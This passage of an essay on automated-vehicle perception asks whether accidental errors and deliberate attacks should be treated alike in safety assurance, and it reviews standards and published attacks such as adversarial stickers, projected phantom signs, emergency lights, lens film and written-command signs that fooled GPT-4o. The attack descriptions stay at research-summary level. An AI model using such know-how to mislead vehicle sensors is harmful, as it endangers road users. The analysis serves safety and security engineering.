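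The paper justifies this choice partly by saying that ISO/SAE 21434 concentrates on managing risk during development and leaves specific attacks out of scope. The paper appeared in March 2021, five months before the final standard, which also covers production, operation and decommissioning and requires developers to analyse threat scenarios for their own products. A weaker version of the paper's point still holds, because the standard sets out a process and does not prescribe technical solutions, so a developer could not use it to find out how well a camera must perform under attack.

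The disagreement arises partly because the two sides are answering different questions. ISO 21448's causal chain describes how an error arises, and an adversarial patch fits that description as well as glare does. The standard's scope clause determines which causes a company must address to comply, and its cybersecurity exclusion suggests that patches are not among them. Abrecht and colleagues can therefore be right about the mechanism even if a company that ignored patches would still comply with the standard.

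The patch fits the chain better than it fits the standard's treatment of risk. Abrecht and colleagues describe safety risk as the product of exposure and severity. Developers can estimate how often low sun shines into a camera, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often a vehicle will encounter an adversarial sticker.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as software that optimises engine performance, which does not require an understanding of the road.

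For perception, the ISO specification mainly adds a model of what causes errors in AI systems and guidance on arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also provides a method for deriving safety requirements from the model, and guidance on data sets, testing and monitoring in use. ISO says that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so the specification concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

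The document's introduction covers malfunctions and functional insufficiencies but has no third category for attacks. It describes how the document relates to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and three other publications on AI or automated driving, but not to any cybersecurity standard. No clause or annex title mentions security, attacks or adversarial inputs, though a clause could still contain guidance on them, for instance among the root causes of errors or the methods for testing an AI component.

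Developers still have some reason to consider adversarial inputs under ISO/PAS 8800. Abrecht and colleagues, who count susceptibility to such inputs as brittleness, write that the idea of safety concerns inspired the specification during its drafting. An insufficiency that makes a network miss signs in poor light also needs attention under ISO/PAS 8800, whether or not a sticker can exploit it. But the specification leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level work under standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. To decide whether a hostile sticker belongs in that analysis, a developer therefore has to return to the scope clause of ISO 21448.

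## Cases that are hard to classify

Low sun on a stop sign is plainly an accident. A sticker that somebody computed to fool a car's detector, and put on the sign to cause a crash, is plainly an attack. Many documented cases have some features of both, and four questions help to sort them:

- Did a person cause the condition that led to the error?
- Did that person aim at the vehicle, meaning that they wanted to affect an automated car?
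- Did somebody design the input against a model, using knowledge or tests of how perception software behaves?
- Did anybody intend harm, meaning injury or damage?

An answer to one question does not settle the others:

| Case | Person caused it? | Aimed at the vehicle? | Designed against a model? | Harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun hides a stop sign | No | No | No | No |
| A striped fence confuses a stereo camera | Yes | No | No | No |
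| A police car's flashing lights hide it from a detector | Yes | No | No | No |
| A protester puts a traffic cone on a driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody paints false lane lines to cause a crash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian wears a pattern made to defeat surveillance cameras | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A test engineer computes a sign that fools the detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
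| An attacker puts up such a sign to cause a crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The painted lines, the pedestrian and the attacker's sign are hypothetical. The pedestrian might be wearing something like the T-shirt that hid its wearer from a detector in simulated drives. The pedestrian may not have thought about cars, but a car could still fail to brake for them. Classifying by malice alone separates two of these eight cases from the other six and groups the test engineer's computed sign with the sun.

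### Stripes as architecture and as bait

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras a short distance apart. The software finds the same point in both images and measures the disparity *d*, the number of pixels by which its position differs. The distance to the point is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

where *B* is the gap between the cameras and *f* is their focal length in pixels. With a gap of 30 centimetres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wall 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. Now suppose the wall has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, or every 7.5 centimetres on the wall. Each stripe in one image matches several stripes in the other about equally well. If the software picks a neighbouring stripe, the disparity becomes 25 or 15 pixels and the wall appears to be 12 or 20 metres away. The car may then brake too early or too late.

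The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found this weakness in every sensor, algorithm and AI model they tested, but the announcement gives no success rates. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says such errors can also happen "naturally", and the university gives the example of stripes on a fence, which someone built without cameras in mind.

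It can be hard to tell whether someone designed a striped pattern to fool a model. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compares a patch computed pixel by pixel with one assembled from simple features, such as repeated blocks and hollow areas, that earlier tests on models had shown to be effective. A builder could choose similar features for decoration. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that plain repetition often fails in a small patch, so they also optimised the intervals in the pattern. A small patch with tuned spacing is therefore better evidence that someone targeted a model than a long striped wall is.

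### Emergency lights

Police cars carry flashing lights so that people will notice them, but the lights can make the cars harder for software to detect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, with the lights off for 15 seconds and on for 15 seconds, and ran the video through four publicly available detectors. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. Bright light scatters inside the lens and changes the tones of the car's image from frame to frame. The effect occurred mainly in the dark, and adding a tracker did not remove it.

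The study came after 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It doesn't show that the emergency lights caused those crashes, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors. They also note that distracted drivers were a primary cause.

Feldman and colleagues describe two threat models for emergency vehicle lights. In the unintentional one, an emergency vehicle is parked in the road at night with its lights on, and the driver of an approaching car is not paying attention. In the intentional one, an attacker switches on the same kind of lights to disrupt either any passing car or a particular one. The attacker does not need to compute a pattern and can buy the lights online, as the researchers did.

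When the researchers reported their results, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Tesla's description covers an attacker who uses emergency lights to cause errors, but not a police officer who uses them for their normal purpose.

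Errors in thermal cameras are similarly hard to classify. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) describes three weaknesses that nearby heat sources can trigger, making a vehicle miss real obstacles or detect ones that are not there.

### Projected and advertised signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also made a Tesla brake by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. They call such flat images "phantoms".

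The software correctly recognised the shape of a stop sign or a person in these pictures but treated the picture as the real thing. This error did not depend on a weakness in one particular network, and Nassi and colleagues needed no inside knowledge of the model to cause it. They used an algorithm to place the sign in the advertisement, but its purpose was to hide the sign from people. The same error could occur if an insurance company showed a stop sign in an advertisement about careful driving.

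Some attackers might still tailor an ordinary picture to the system. *MobilBye* (2019) tested 21 projected speed limits on a Mobileye 630 camera. The camera ignored most of the invented limits but read 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and 180 as 110. A projector on a drone also made the camera report a limit of 90 km/h on a city street where the limit was 30. The experimenters had learned something about the model, but they projected a sign that a driver might see elsewhere.

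The person who puts a misleading sign by the road may be innocent. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack in which somebody breaks into a printing company's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. Neither the printers nor drivers who pass the finished poster notice the sign. The workers who put up the poster create the hazard without intending harm, and the intruder may never come near the road. Investigators who asked only about the workers' intentions would wrongly conclude that the error was accidental.

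### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel urged people to put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis. California regulators were about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services in the city. Fortune (2023) quotes the group's instructions, which included "Make sure the car is empty." The local broadcaster KQED describes two masked people placing a cone on a car, which flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was. The protesters checked that nobody was inside before leaving.

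The protesters clearly targeted the car, but an ordinary traffic cone is not an adversarial example, and there may not have been a perception error. According to the local news site Mission Local, the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, so the software could have recognised the cone correctly and stopped as its developers intended. Stopping would also be right if a firefighter had put the cone in front of the car.

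Whether the protesters intended harm depends partly on how harm is defined. They took care not to trap passengers, and one organiser told reporters that the cones were meant to be a "funny image". But they intended to disable the cars, and a disabled car can obstruct other people. The group itself complained that driverless taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

### Worn and planted lane markings

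Where two lanes diverge, a faded lane line can leave a slanting line as the clearest mark on the road. A lane-keeping system may follow the slanting line out of the lane, much as the Tesla in Mountain View followed lines into the gore. Somebody could produce exactly the same view by covering the correct line with road-coloured tape. If the camera records the same sequence of images, the same software will calculate the same path, whether the correct line faded or somebody covered it.

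Bayes' theorem shows how little the images can reveal in this case. Let *E* be the recorded images:

P(planted | *E*) / P(worn | *E*) = [P(*E* | planted) / P(*E* | worn)] × [P(planted) / P(worn)]

If planted and worn markings are equally likely to produce these images, the first ratio on the right is 1. An investigator who thought planting was a thousand times less likely than wear before seeing the images should still think so afterwards. Other evidence can change the odds. If the car passed the day before and recorded a complete line, gradual wear becomes a poor explanation, although a road crew could have made the change overnight. Traces of glue would be stronger evidence of planting, but finding them would require inspecting the road.

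Plain false lines may be harder to distinguish from wear than a computed pattern, such as the grey stains on a fake road repair that misled openpilot. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a projector that put false lines on a test track. It says that the lines look authentic to both cameras and people, and that they exploit "the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". The attack appears in the data as a large steering deviation with almost no extra processing time, which is also what one would expect from misleading worn lines. The experimenters' log records the type of attack, but they knew it because they controlled the projector.

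Mirrors produce a similar problem for lidar, because they reflect the laser in the same way whether or not someone placed them to cause an error. A mirror can reflect the laser towards another object and create a ghost, or deflect it so that a real obstacle disappears. *MirrorDrift* (2026) notes that earlier work on localization treated ghost points from reflective surfaces as incidental effects of the environment, and it uses a moving mirror to create them on purpose. Yahia, Alla and colleagues called their mirror experiments "spoofing attacks" in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), but a 2026 version calls them "mirror-induced perception failures". That version, listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle-security conference, reports that mirrors as small as 0.18 square metres caused false detections and unsafe driving on a car running Autoware.

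### Tape over a sensor

An attacker can also alter the car itself without touching its software. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, a paper in the USENIX programme, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested a transparent film, which bends light by a fixed angle, on the cameras and lidar of an autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift would make a lidar point 10 metres straight ahead appear about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

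The film disrupted lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the car's movement, which could send the car into the opposite lane. It changed the detected positions of objects but hardly affected the detectors' confidence, so a monitor that looks only for low confidence could miss the attack. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that the sensors are accessible from outside the car and owners rarely check them for tape.

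Whether the change is on the road or on the car affects who is at risk and how engineers can find it. A sticker on a stop sign can mislead every susceptible car that passes, but only at that junction, whereas film on a sensor affects one car wherever it goes. If a car's lane estimates are off by the same angle on every road, the cause is probably on the car. The error alone doesn't show whether anyone acted deliberately, because a knock or a careless repair that turns the camera can produce the same error as film, but an inspection would find the film.

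Even after an inspection, it can be hard to tell whether a scratch on a camera lens was accidental or deliberate. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack in which a small scratch turns compact light sources in the scene into streaks, which change the distances that software estimates from a single camera. An attacker would have to calculate the right scratch in advance, but Possenti and colleagues list lens damage as a normal source of camera faults, and Feldman and colleagues note that everyday use leaves microscopic scratches that cause flare. The error also requires both the scratched lens and a light in the scene.

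### The test engineer

A test engineer may deliberately search for inputs that make a detector fail, to find weaknesses before customers do. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does something similar in simulation. It tests a car's approach to a stop sign with an altered appearance, then adds severe sun glare in one test and fog and low light in another. With the altered sign and glare, the detector was too unreliable for safe driving, and even small changes in the sun's height had a large effect.

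Some safety tests combine a condition that an engineer designed, such as an altered road sign, with one that occurs naturally, such as glare. If the detector recognises the altered sign in ordinary light but misses it in glare, neither "attack" nor "weather" fully describes the cause. The engineer is deliberately trying to make the vehicle's perception fail, and may use detailed knowledge of its network to do so, but intends to prevent harm. If the engineer left the altered sign beside a public road by mistake, a passing car could fail in exactly the same way as in a hostile attack.

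The researchers who fooled Teslas with projected pictures were in a similar position, as they kept Tesla and Mobileye informed of their results. Cases in which somebody designed an input and used it to hurt people are much harder to find. In the abstract of his VehicleSec '26 talk, the computer scientist Stefan Savage says there is "little evidence" outside research of attacks like the remote takeovers that researchers have demonstrated. He is writing about vehicle hacking in general, so this is only indirect evidence about patterned stickers.

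### What the vehicle's data can answer

The car's data can show whether a person caused the condition more often than it can answer the other three questions. Its images may show a police car, a printed sign or somebody carrying a cone. They are less useful for explaining a scratched lens or a faded line, and some attacks look like broken equipment. In one test of malware hidden in a lidar, the attackers cut off the point cloud and the vehicle made an emergency stop that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes as "indistinguishable from a benign fault".

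Nassi and colleagues say that phantom attacks leave no traces at the scene, so the car's recording may be the only evidence of one. A sign shown for 125 milliseconds appears in only four or five frames at 36 frames a second, the rate of the Tesla camera in the emergency-light study.

Engineers can partly test whether somebody designed an input to fool a model. They could take images of a sign with a suspicious sticker, digitally replace the sticker with each of 999 ordinary ones of the same size, and run the network on every version. If the original lowers the sign's score more than every replacement does, an ordinary sticker would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that.

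However, investigators would be examining the sticker because the car had missed the sign. If a fleet passes 100,000 signs with ordinary stickers, about 100 of those stickers will be that effective by chance. The result would therefore support, but not prove, the suspicion that someone designed the sticker to fool the car. The test also cannot identify an attacker who used plain stripes or an ordinary picture of a stop sign.

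A car's data can show that somebody deliberately targeted it only if the sensors recorded the act, as they might when a protester runs up with a cone. The data alone cannot establish whether anybody intended harm. A camera might record the protesters looking through the window for passengers, but their reasons for stopping the car are known only because they told reporters.

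## Whether intent matters for safety assurance

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Developers usually set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that many engineers call a safety case. If a detector sometimes misses stop signs, its developer could write one argument that covers every cause of a miss, or could treat hostile stickers separately. The case for a single argument that ignores intent has five premises:

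1. Assurance has to show that the risk of harm is acceptable.
2. The harm is the same whatever caused the error.
3. Chance errors and attacks exploit the same weakness.
4. The same measures reduce both.
5. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of both in the same way.

If all five premises are true, engineers gain nothing by asking whether somebody meant to cause an error. The premise about likelihood is the weakest.

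### Acceptable risk as the goal

Most definitions of safety do not depend on intent. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in several standards. ISO 26262, for example, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E is a partial exception, because it defines a mishap as an event resulting in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. Read literally, this excludes a crash that an attacker planned. But the same standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury, and a detector that a sticker can fool is plausibly such a condition.

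If the goal is an acceptable risk of harm, a developer who leaves out attacks has left out part of the risk. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes a growing view that "if it's not secure, it's not safe" and examines how security might affect an existing safety case. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, in its own *Security-informed safety* (2023), calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security. For example, if a safety case claims that a car will stop at stop signs because both its camera and its map record them, an assessor considering security would ask whether one person could alter both the sign and the map data.

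One objection to this approach is that it has no obvious limit, but developers could include only the attacks that depend on a weakness in the automated car. That would cover a small sticker that misleads the car without affecting human drivers, but not a brick dropped from a bridge, which would injure people in any vehicle and which nobody expects a carmaker to prevent. Some cases would remain arguable, such as removing a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. ISO 26262 allows for this kind of judgement because it defines unreasonable risk with reference to "valid societal moral concepts".

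Koopman and Widen instead object that a low total risk isn't enough. In their example, a fleet of automated cars halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would not accept. They therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, and a limit on total risk would normally be only one of them.

Intent does matter in one of Koopman and Widen's examples, Tesla's recall of a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs at up to 9 km/h. They argue that even if rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions, people would probably still consider the risk unreasonable, because the company had automated a traffic violation. A car that misses a stop sign in glare might cross the line at the same speed. But the two cases differ in the developer's intent, not an attacker's, so the example gives no reason to treat glare differently from a sticker that an attacker put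 on the sign.

### Whether the harm is the same

A cyclist hit at a junction suffers the same injury whether the car missed the stop sign because of sunlight or a sticker. Koopman and Widen include this idea in their definition of a loss: "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred."

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, apply similar reasoning to the analysis of attacks. They shift attention from the threat that triggers a loss to the structure that left the system vulnerable. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the control actions that could lead to them. They consider deliberate acts only at the end, when they list the possible causes of each unsafe control action.

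*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* shows how this works for automatic emergency braking. The researchers used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from the same systems approach. They began with five safety constraints, including that the car must brake within a set time when the nearest object ahead is within a set distance. They then identified 21 unsafe control actions by considering how the car might brake when it should not, fail to brake when it should, brake too early or too late, or brake for too long or too short a time. From these they derived 15 hazard scenarios, such as the brakes failing to engage because of a sensor failure.

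The researchers had not considered attackers at that stage. They then matched published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar to the causes in the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios. The braking constraint was the same whether a camera had failed or an adversarial patch had fooled it.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She also argues that security work should extend beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. This broader scope would include stickers placed on road signs to mislead a vehicle's perception system.

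An error caused by an attacker can do more harm on average than a chance error, even if the resulting crashes are equally harmful. Low sun hides signs at both empty and busy junctions, but an attacker can choose a busy junction at a busy hour. Suppose that when a car misses a sign by chance, a crossing vehicle is close enough to be hit 2 per cent of the time, but that this rises to 20 per cent when an attacker has chosen the place and time. Each miss the attacker causes is then ten times as likely to end in a crash.

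The total harm can also depend on how many cars fail together. Koopman and Widen describe a group of driverless taxis that stopped in the streets of San Francisco, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. Somebody with a radio jammer might cause the same failure deliberately. One stopped taxi is mostly a nuisance, but a line of them can block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen therefore include patterns of losses and correlated losses in their definition of risk, and accept that a pattern may matter more than the sum of its losses.

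Engineers can describe all of this without knowing anyone's motives, as long as they know where errors occur, what is nearby and how many cars fail together. The concert caused a correlated failure without an attacker. So the premise is true of a particular error in a particular situation, but not of the average harm per error. People may condemn deliberate harm more strongly or blame the carmaker less for it, but that affects who should be held responsible for a loss, not its size.

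### One weakness or several

Random noise usually has to be fairly strong to make an image classifier fail, while an adversarial change can be too faint for a person to see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the two kinds of failure are nonetheless closely related.

Their explanation is geometric. An image with 3,072 colour values can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier is right about some points in this space and wrong about others. In the simplest case, a flat boundary separates the two regions at a distance *d* from the original image. Random noise with a standard deviation of *σ* per colour value moves the image in a random direction. Only the part of the movement towards the boundary can cause an error, and that part also has a standard deviation of *σ*. If the noise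 causes an error in a fraction *μ* of cases, then

*d* = −*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, *d* is about 0.23. The noise moves the image much further than that, by about *σ*√3072, or 5.5. Nearly all of this movement is in directions that make no difference to the label. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth of the size.

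The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on the public image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they measured how much noise produced a 1 per cent error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. With noise added, a network classified one picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

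The paper also uses a theorem that holds for any network. If a network misclassifies a fraction *μ* (below one half) of the versions of an image with added Gaussian noise, at least half of those versions are within a distance of −*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The theorem applies only to images that already contain noise, so the evidence for clean images is experimental.

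An ordinary technical process can have effects that look like an attack. Ford and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet pictures with severe added noise, and it classified 57 per cent of them correctly. When the same pictures were JPEG-compressed, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although people can barely see the difference. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle" to "submarine".

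These results cover only part of the problem, because Ford and colleagues tested image classifiers on digital pictures and did not use cameras, detectors or physical objects. They were explaining why very small changes can fool a classifier, whereas a sticker makes a large change to a small part of the scene. Random noise also differs from the conditions that drivers meet. Training with noise raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on noisy pictures from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 60 to 54 per cent. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples classified 55 per cent of images correctly after a severe change in contrast, compared with 86 per cent for an ordinary network. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits became more resistant to small adversarial changes but no better at classifying noisy images.

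Later driving research gives some support to the idea that accidental errors and deliberate attacks share a weakness. In the 2026 experiments with flat posters, an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, placed on the road surface, also produced ghost vehicles, though less often than the best designed posters. Flashing emergency lights confuse a detector in the same way whether a police officer or an attacker switches them on.

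Other attacks have no close accidental counterpart. The signs with written commands worked well on GPT-4o because it could read them, a weakness that tests in fog or noise would probably not reveal. As of 2025, Yan and Yin knew of several studies connecting a network's resistance to attack with the uncertainty of its predictions, but reported that nobody had extended them to automated driving. An engineer who relies on an accidental error and an attack having the same weakness therefore has to show that this is true for that particular error and attack.

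### Measures that reduce both

Some protective measures work regardless of the cause. A car that slows down near every mapped junction has more time to recognise a sign, whether glare or a sticker makes it hard to read. Others help only against particular causes, and making a system more resistant to one cause can make it less resistant to another, as the results in fog and altered contrast show.

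The braking study, *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, appears to show a clear conflict between protecting against errors and protecting against attacks. In its simulation, a car approached a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jammed the car's radar. The study compared two tracker settings, one that confirmed an object after two detections in two scans and one that required nine in twelve. The stricter setting led to more crashes, while the looser one sometimes made the car brake too soon.

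The stricter rule is much better at rejecting random false alarms. If each scan independently had a 1 in 10 chance of a false detection, the probability of two in a row would be 1 in 100, while the probability of at least nine in twelve would be about 1 in 6 million. But the stricter rule also takes at least nine scans to confirm a real pedestrian, and the jammed radar detected the pedestrian late.

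This objection to ignoring intent is weaker than it first appears. Anything that made the radar detect the pedestrian late, such as a fault, would leave the car just as short of time. The conflict between avoiding false alarms and avoiding missed objects exists even without an attacker. An attacker changes how often late detections occur, and therefore which setting is better.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* compares an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist small adversarial changes. The second made more mistakes on ordinary images and fewer on altered ones, so its overall error rate was lower only if an attacker was present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. For example, the break-even point would be 7.1 per cent if the second classifier made 4 more errors per 100 ordinary images and 52 fewer per 100 altered images, since 4/(4 + 52) is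 about 0.071.

Far fewer than 7 per cent of road signs are likely to carry adversarial stickers, so a developer who counted only errors would choose the ordinary network. If an error during an attack did ten times as much harm on average as an accidental one, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8 per cent. The developer would still need to estimate how often attacks occur. The premise that the same measures reduce both accidental errors and those caused by attacks therefore depends partly on the premise that engineers can estimate how likely each kind is.

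### Exposure, mileage and attack feasibility

Safety engineers usually estimate how often something dangerous will happen from test mileage or from the exposure ratings of ISO 26262. By the standard's usual guide, a situation is rated E4 if it occupies more than 10 per cent of driving time and E2 if it occupies less than 1 per cent.

Security engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 instead rate the feasibility of an attack, from very low to high. One accepted method considers how long the attack would take, how much expertise and inside knowledge it requires, what opportunities the attacker would have and what equipment is necessary. The three approaches measure different things:

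| | Exposure rating | Test mileage | Attack feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often a situation occurs | How often the car fails | How easily somebody could carry out an attack |
| Main evidence | Weather, traffic and driving records | Recorded drives | Judgements about skill, time, access and equipment |
| What can make it out of date | A change in where or when the car drives | New software or different roads | A published method or cheaper equipment |

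An attack can have a high feasibility rating and still be rare. Anyone can let the air out of a parked car's tyres, but most parked cars are left alone. To estimate how often an attack will happen, an engineer would also need to know how many people want to carry it out, which the rating does not measure.

The rating can also change suddenly. Designing a sticker for an unfamiliar detector may take considerable expertise, but once someone publishes a pattern that works, the next attacker needs only a printer and a few minutes beside a sign. Publishing research on a natural hazard such as low sun does not make it more frequent.

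Test mileage has a related weakness. If no adversarial sticker was on the route, three million kilometres without a failure reveal nothing about how the car would respond to one. The braking researchers consider hundreds of millions of miles of test driving unrealistic even for accidents, and they recommend simulating selected scenarios instead. Engineers can simulate a sticker as easily as glare if they know what it looks like. This suggests dividing the estimate for each cause into three parts:

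P(harm) = P(condition) × P(miss | condition) × P(harm | miss and condition)

Engineers can use weather records and the sun's position to estimate how often a car will face low sun, tests to estimate how often low sun causes a perception error, and traffic data to estimate how often that error leads to a crash. They can use similar tests to estimate how often a known sticker causes an error, but how often a car will encounter the sticker depends on how many attackers there are and what they want. Crash estimates based on ordinary traffic data may also be too low, because an attacker can choose the junction.

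Accident rates are hard to estimate too, and accident statistics are not precise. Koopman and Widen share the concern of Abrecht and colleagues that many rare hazards may together be too likely to ignore. But an attacker has a reason to look for situations that a car handles badly, whereas an unfamiliar vehicle does not become more common at a junction just because the car handles it badly there.

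### Rare errors that are easy to find

A very low rate of chance errors is a poor measure of how easily an attacker can find one. In the geometric formula, reducing the error rate in noise by a factor of 10,000, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. The attacker therefore needs a change only about twice as large.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* cites an extreme case in which a network made fewer than one error in 100 million random tests, yet an adversary could reliably find errors. The data set was a simple mathematical construction, so the result shows that this is possible, but not how a road-sign detector behaves.

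Ian Goodfellow's co-authors on the paper argued that a classifier that is wrong about a larger share of possible inputs should generally be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought this share was usually irrelevant. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether different networks make the same ones and whether an attacker can repeat them.

He supported this with the fast gradient sign method, a simple digital attack. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the network's answer worse, then changes every value by the same small amount in that direction. Random noise has essentially no chance of producing this combination of changes, but an attacker can calculate it at once, and it fools most undefended networks.

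An attacker may not need to alter anything. The paper describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker uses an ordinary input and hopes that the network gets it wrong. A patient attacker could drive around a city to find a junction where a particular model already misses the sign on sunny evenings, then send cars there at that hour, so that an error that would otherwise occur by chance happens more often.

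### Two sensors and one object

If a car's camera and lidar each miss a certain kind of object once in 1,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both sensors will miss it once in a million encounters.

Now assume that 5 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as thick fog. In 10 million encounters each sensor misses the object 10,000 times, and 500 of those misses are shared. The remaining misses coincide by chance about 9 times, so both sensors miss the object together about 509 times. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

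In the final scenario, someone makes an object that defeats both sensors 90 per cent of the time and leaves it where 1,000 automated cars pass each day. Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone, which both camera and lidar software missed in miniature tests, suggests such an object is possible.

| Assumption | Misses by both sensors |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10 in 10 million encounters |
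| 5% of misses share a cause | About 500 in 10 million encounters |
| One object defeats both sensors 90% of the time, with 1,000 cars passing a day | 900 a day |

All of these numbers are assumptions, but the comparison does not depend on their exact values. Fog alone raises the figure from 10 to 500, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk fiftyfold even without an attacker. Safety engineers already look for common causes, and thinking about attackers may help them find more.

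The 900 misses a day are different because the developer cannot calculate them from either sensor's ordinary error rate. A test of 10 million encounters before the object appeared would record about 500 joint misses, but the developer could not use it to predict the misses the object later caused. To estimate the future total, they would need to know how many such objects people will make, where they will put them and how long each will stay there.

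A fleet average could also hide the danger. If the whole fleet has 10 million encounters a day, the object raises joint misses from about 500 to about 1,400, which is still only 1.4 in 10,000 encounters. Yet nearly two-thirds of those misses happen in one place. A limit on average risk might allow this, but Koopman and Widen's approach would let the people who use that road set a limit on the risk there.

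### Why not simply remove the sign?

The calculation assumes that an attacker would bother to make a special object. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that covering a stop sign or knocking it down is much easier, and that objection applies here too. Knocking a sign down also hides it from every model of car, in any light and from any angle. A car that can cope with a missing sign, for example by using a map, may also cope with a sticker on the sign.

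This argument partly supports ignoring intent. A requirement to drive safely past a junction whose sign is missing applies whether wind, a vandal or an attacker removed it, and developers can test it by taking the sign away. This approach is less helpful when an attacker wants the car to detect something that isn't there, such as a ghost vehicle, because removing a sign can't produce that error.

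An attacker might prefer a sticker to removing a sign because human drivers are less likely to report a sticker than a missing sign. The paper acknowledges that a less noticeable attack could be easier for the attacker to deny and could go undiscovered for longer, although it found no realistic case in which the change had to be completely invisible.

When an attack can affect many cars, the time before it is discovered matters more. Suppose 1,000 automated cars pass a junction each day. If someone removes a sign and a road crew replaces it after one day, at most 1,000 passes are affected. A sticker that makes only half the cars miss the sign, but stays up for 60 days, causes 30,000 misses. An attacker who wants a single crash might reasonably choose to remove the sign, while one who wants to discredit a company or disrupt its service for weeks has more reason to use the sticker.

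Quick discovery reduces the number of misses from both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. In the two-sensor example, the cars could report every sign that was on the map but missing from the camera's output. If a crew then removed the object two hours after it appeared, there would be about 75 misses in total instead of 900 a day, assuming steady traffic. The crew would not need to know who had put the object there or why.

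### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Intent affects the estimate mainly because an attacker can choose an input that makes the car fail, use it repeatedly and change it after the developer responds. None of these requires malice:

| Effect | Without malice | With malice | What it does to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
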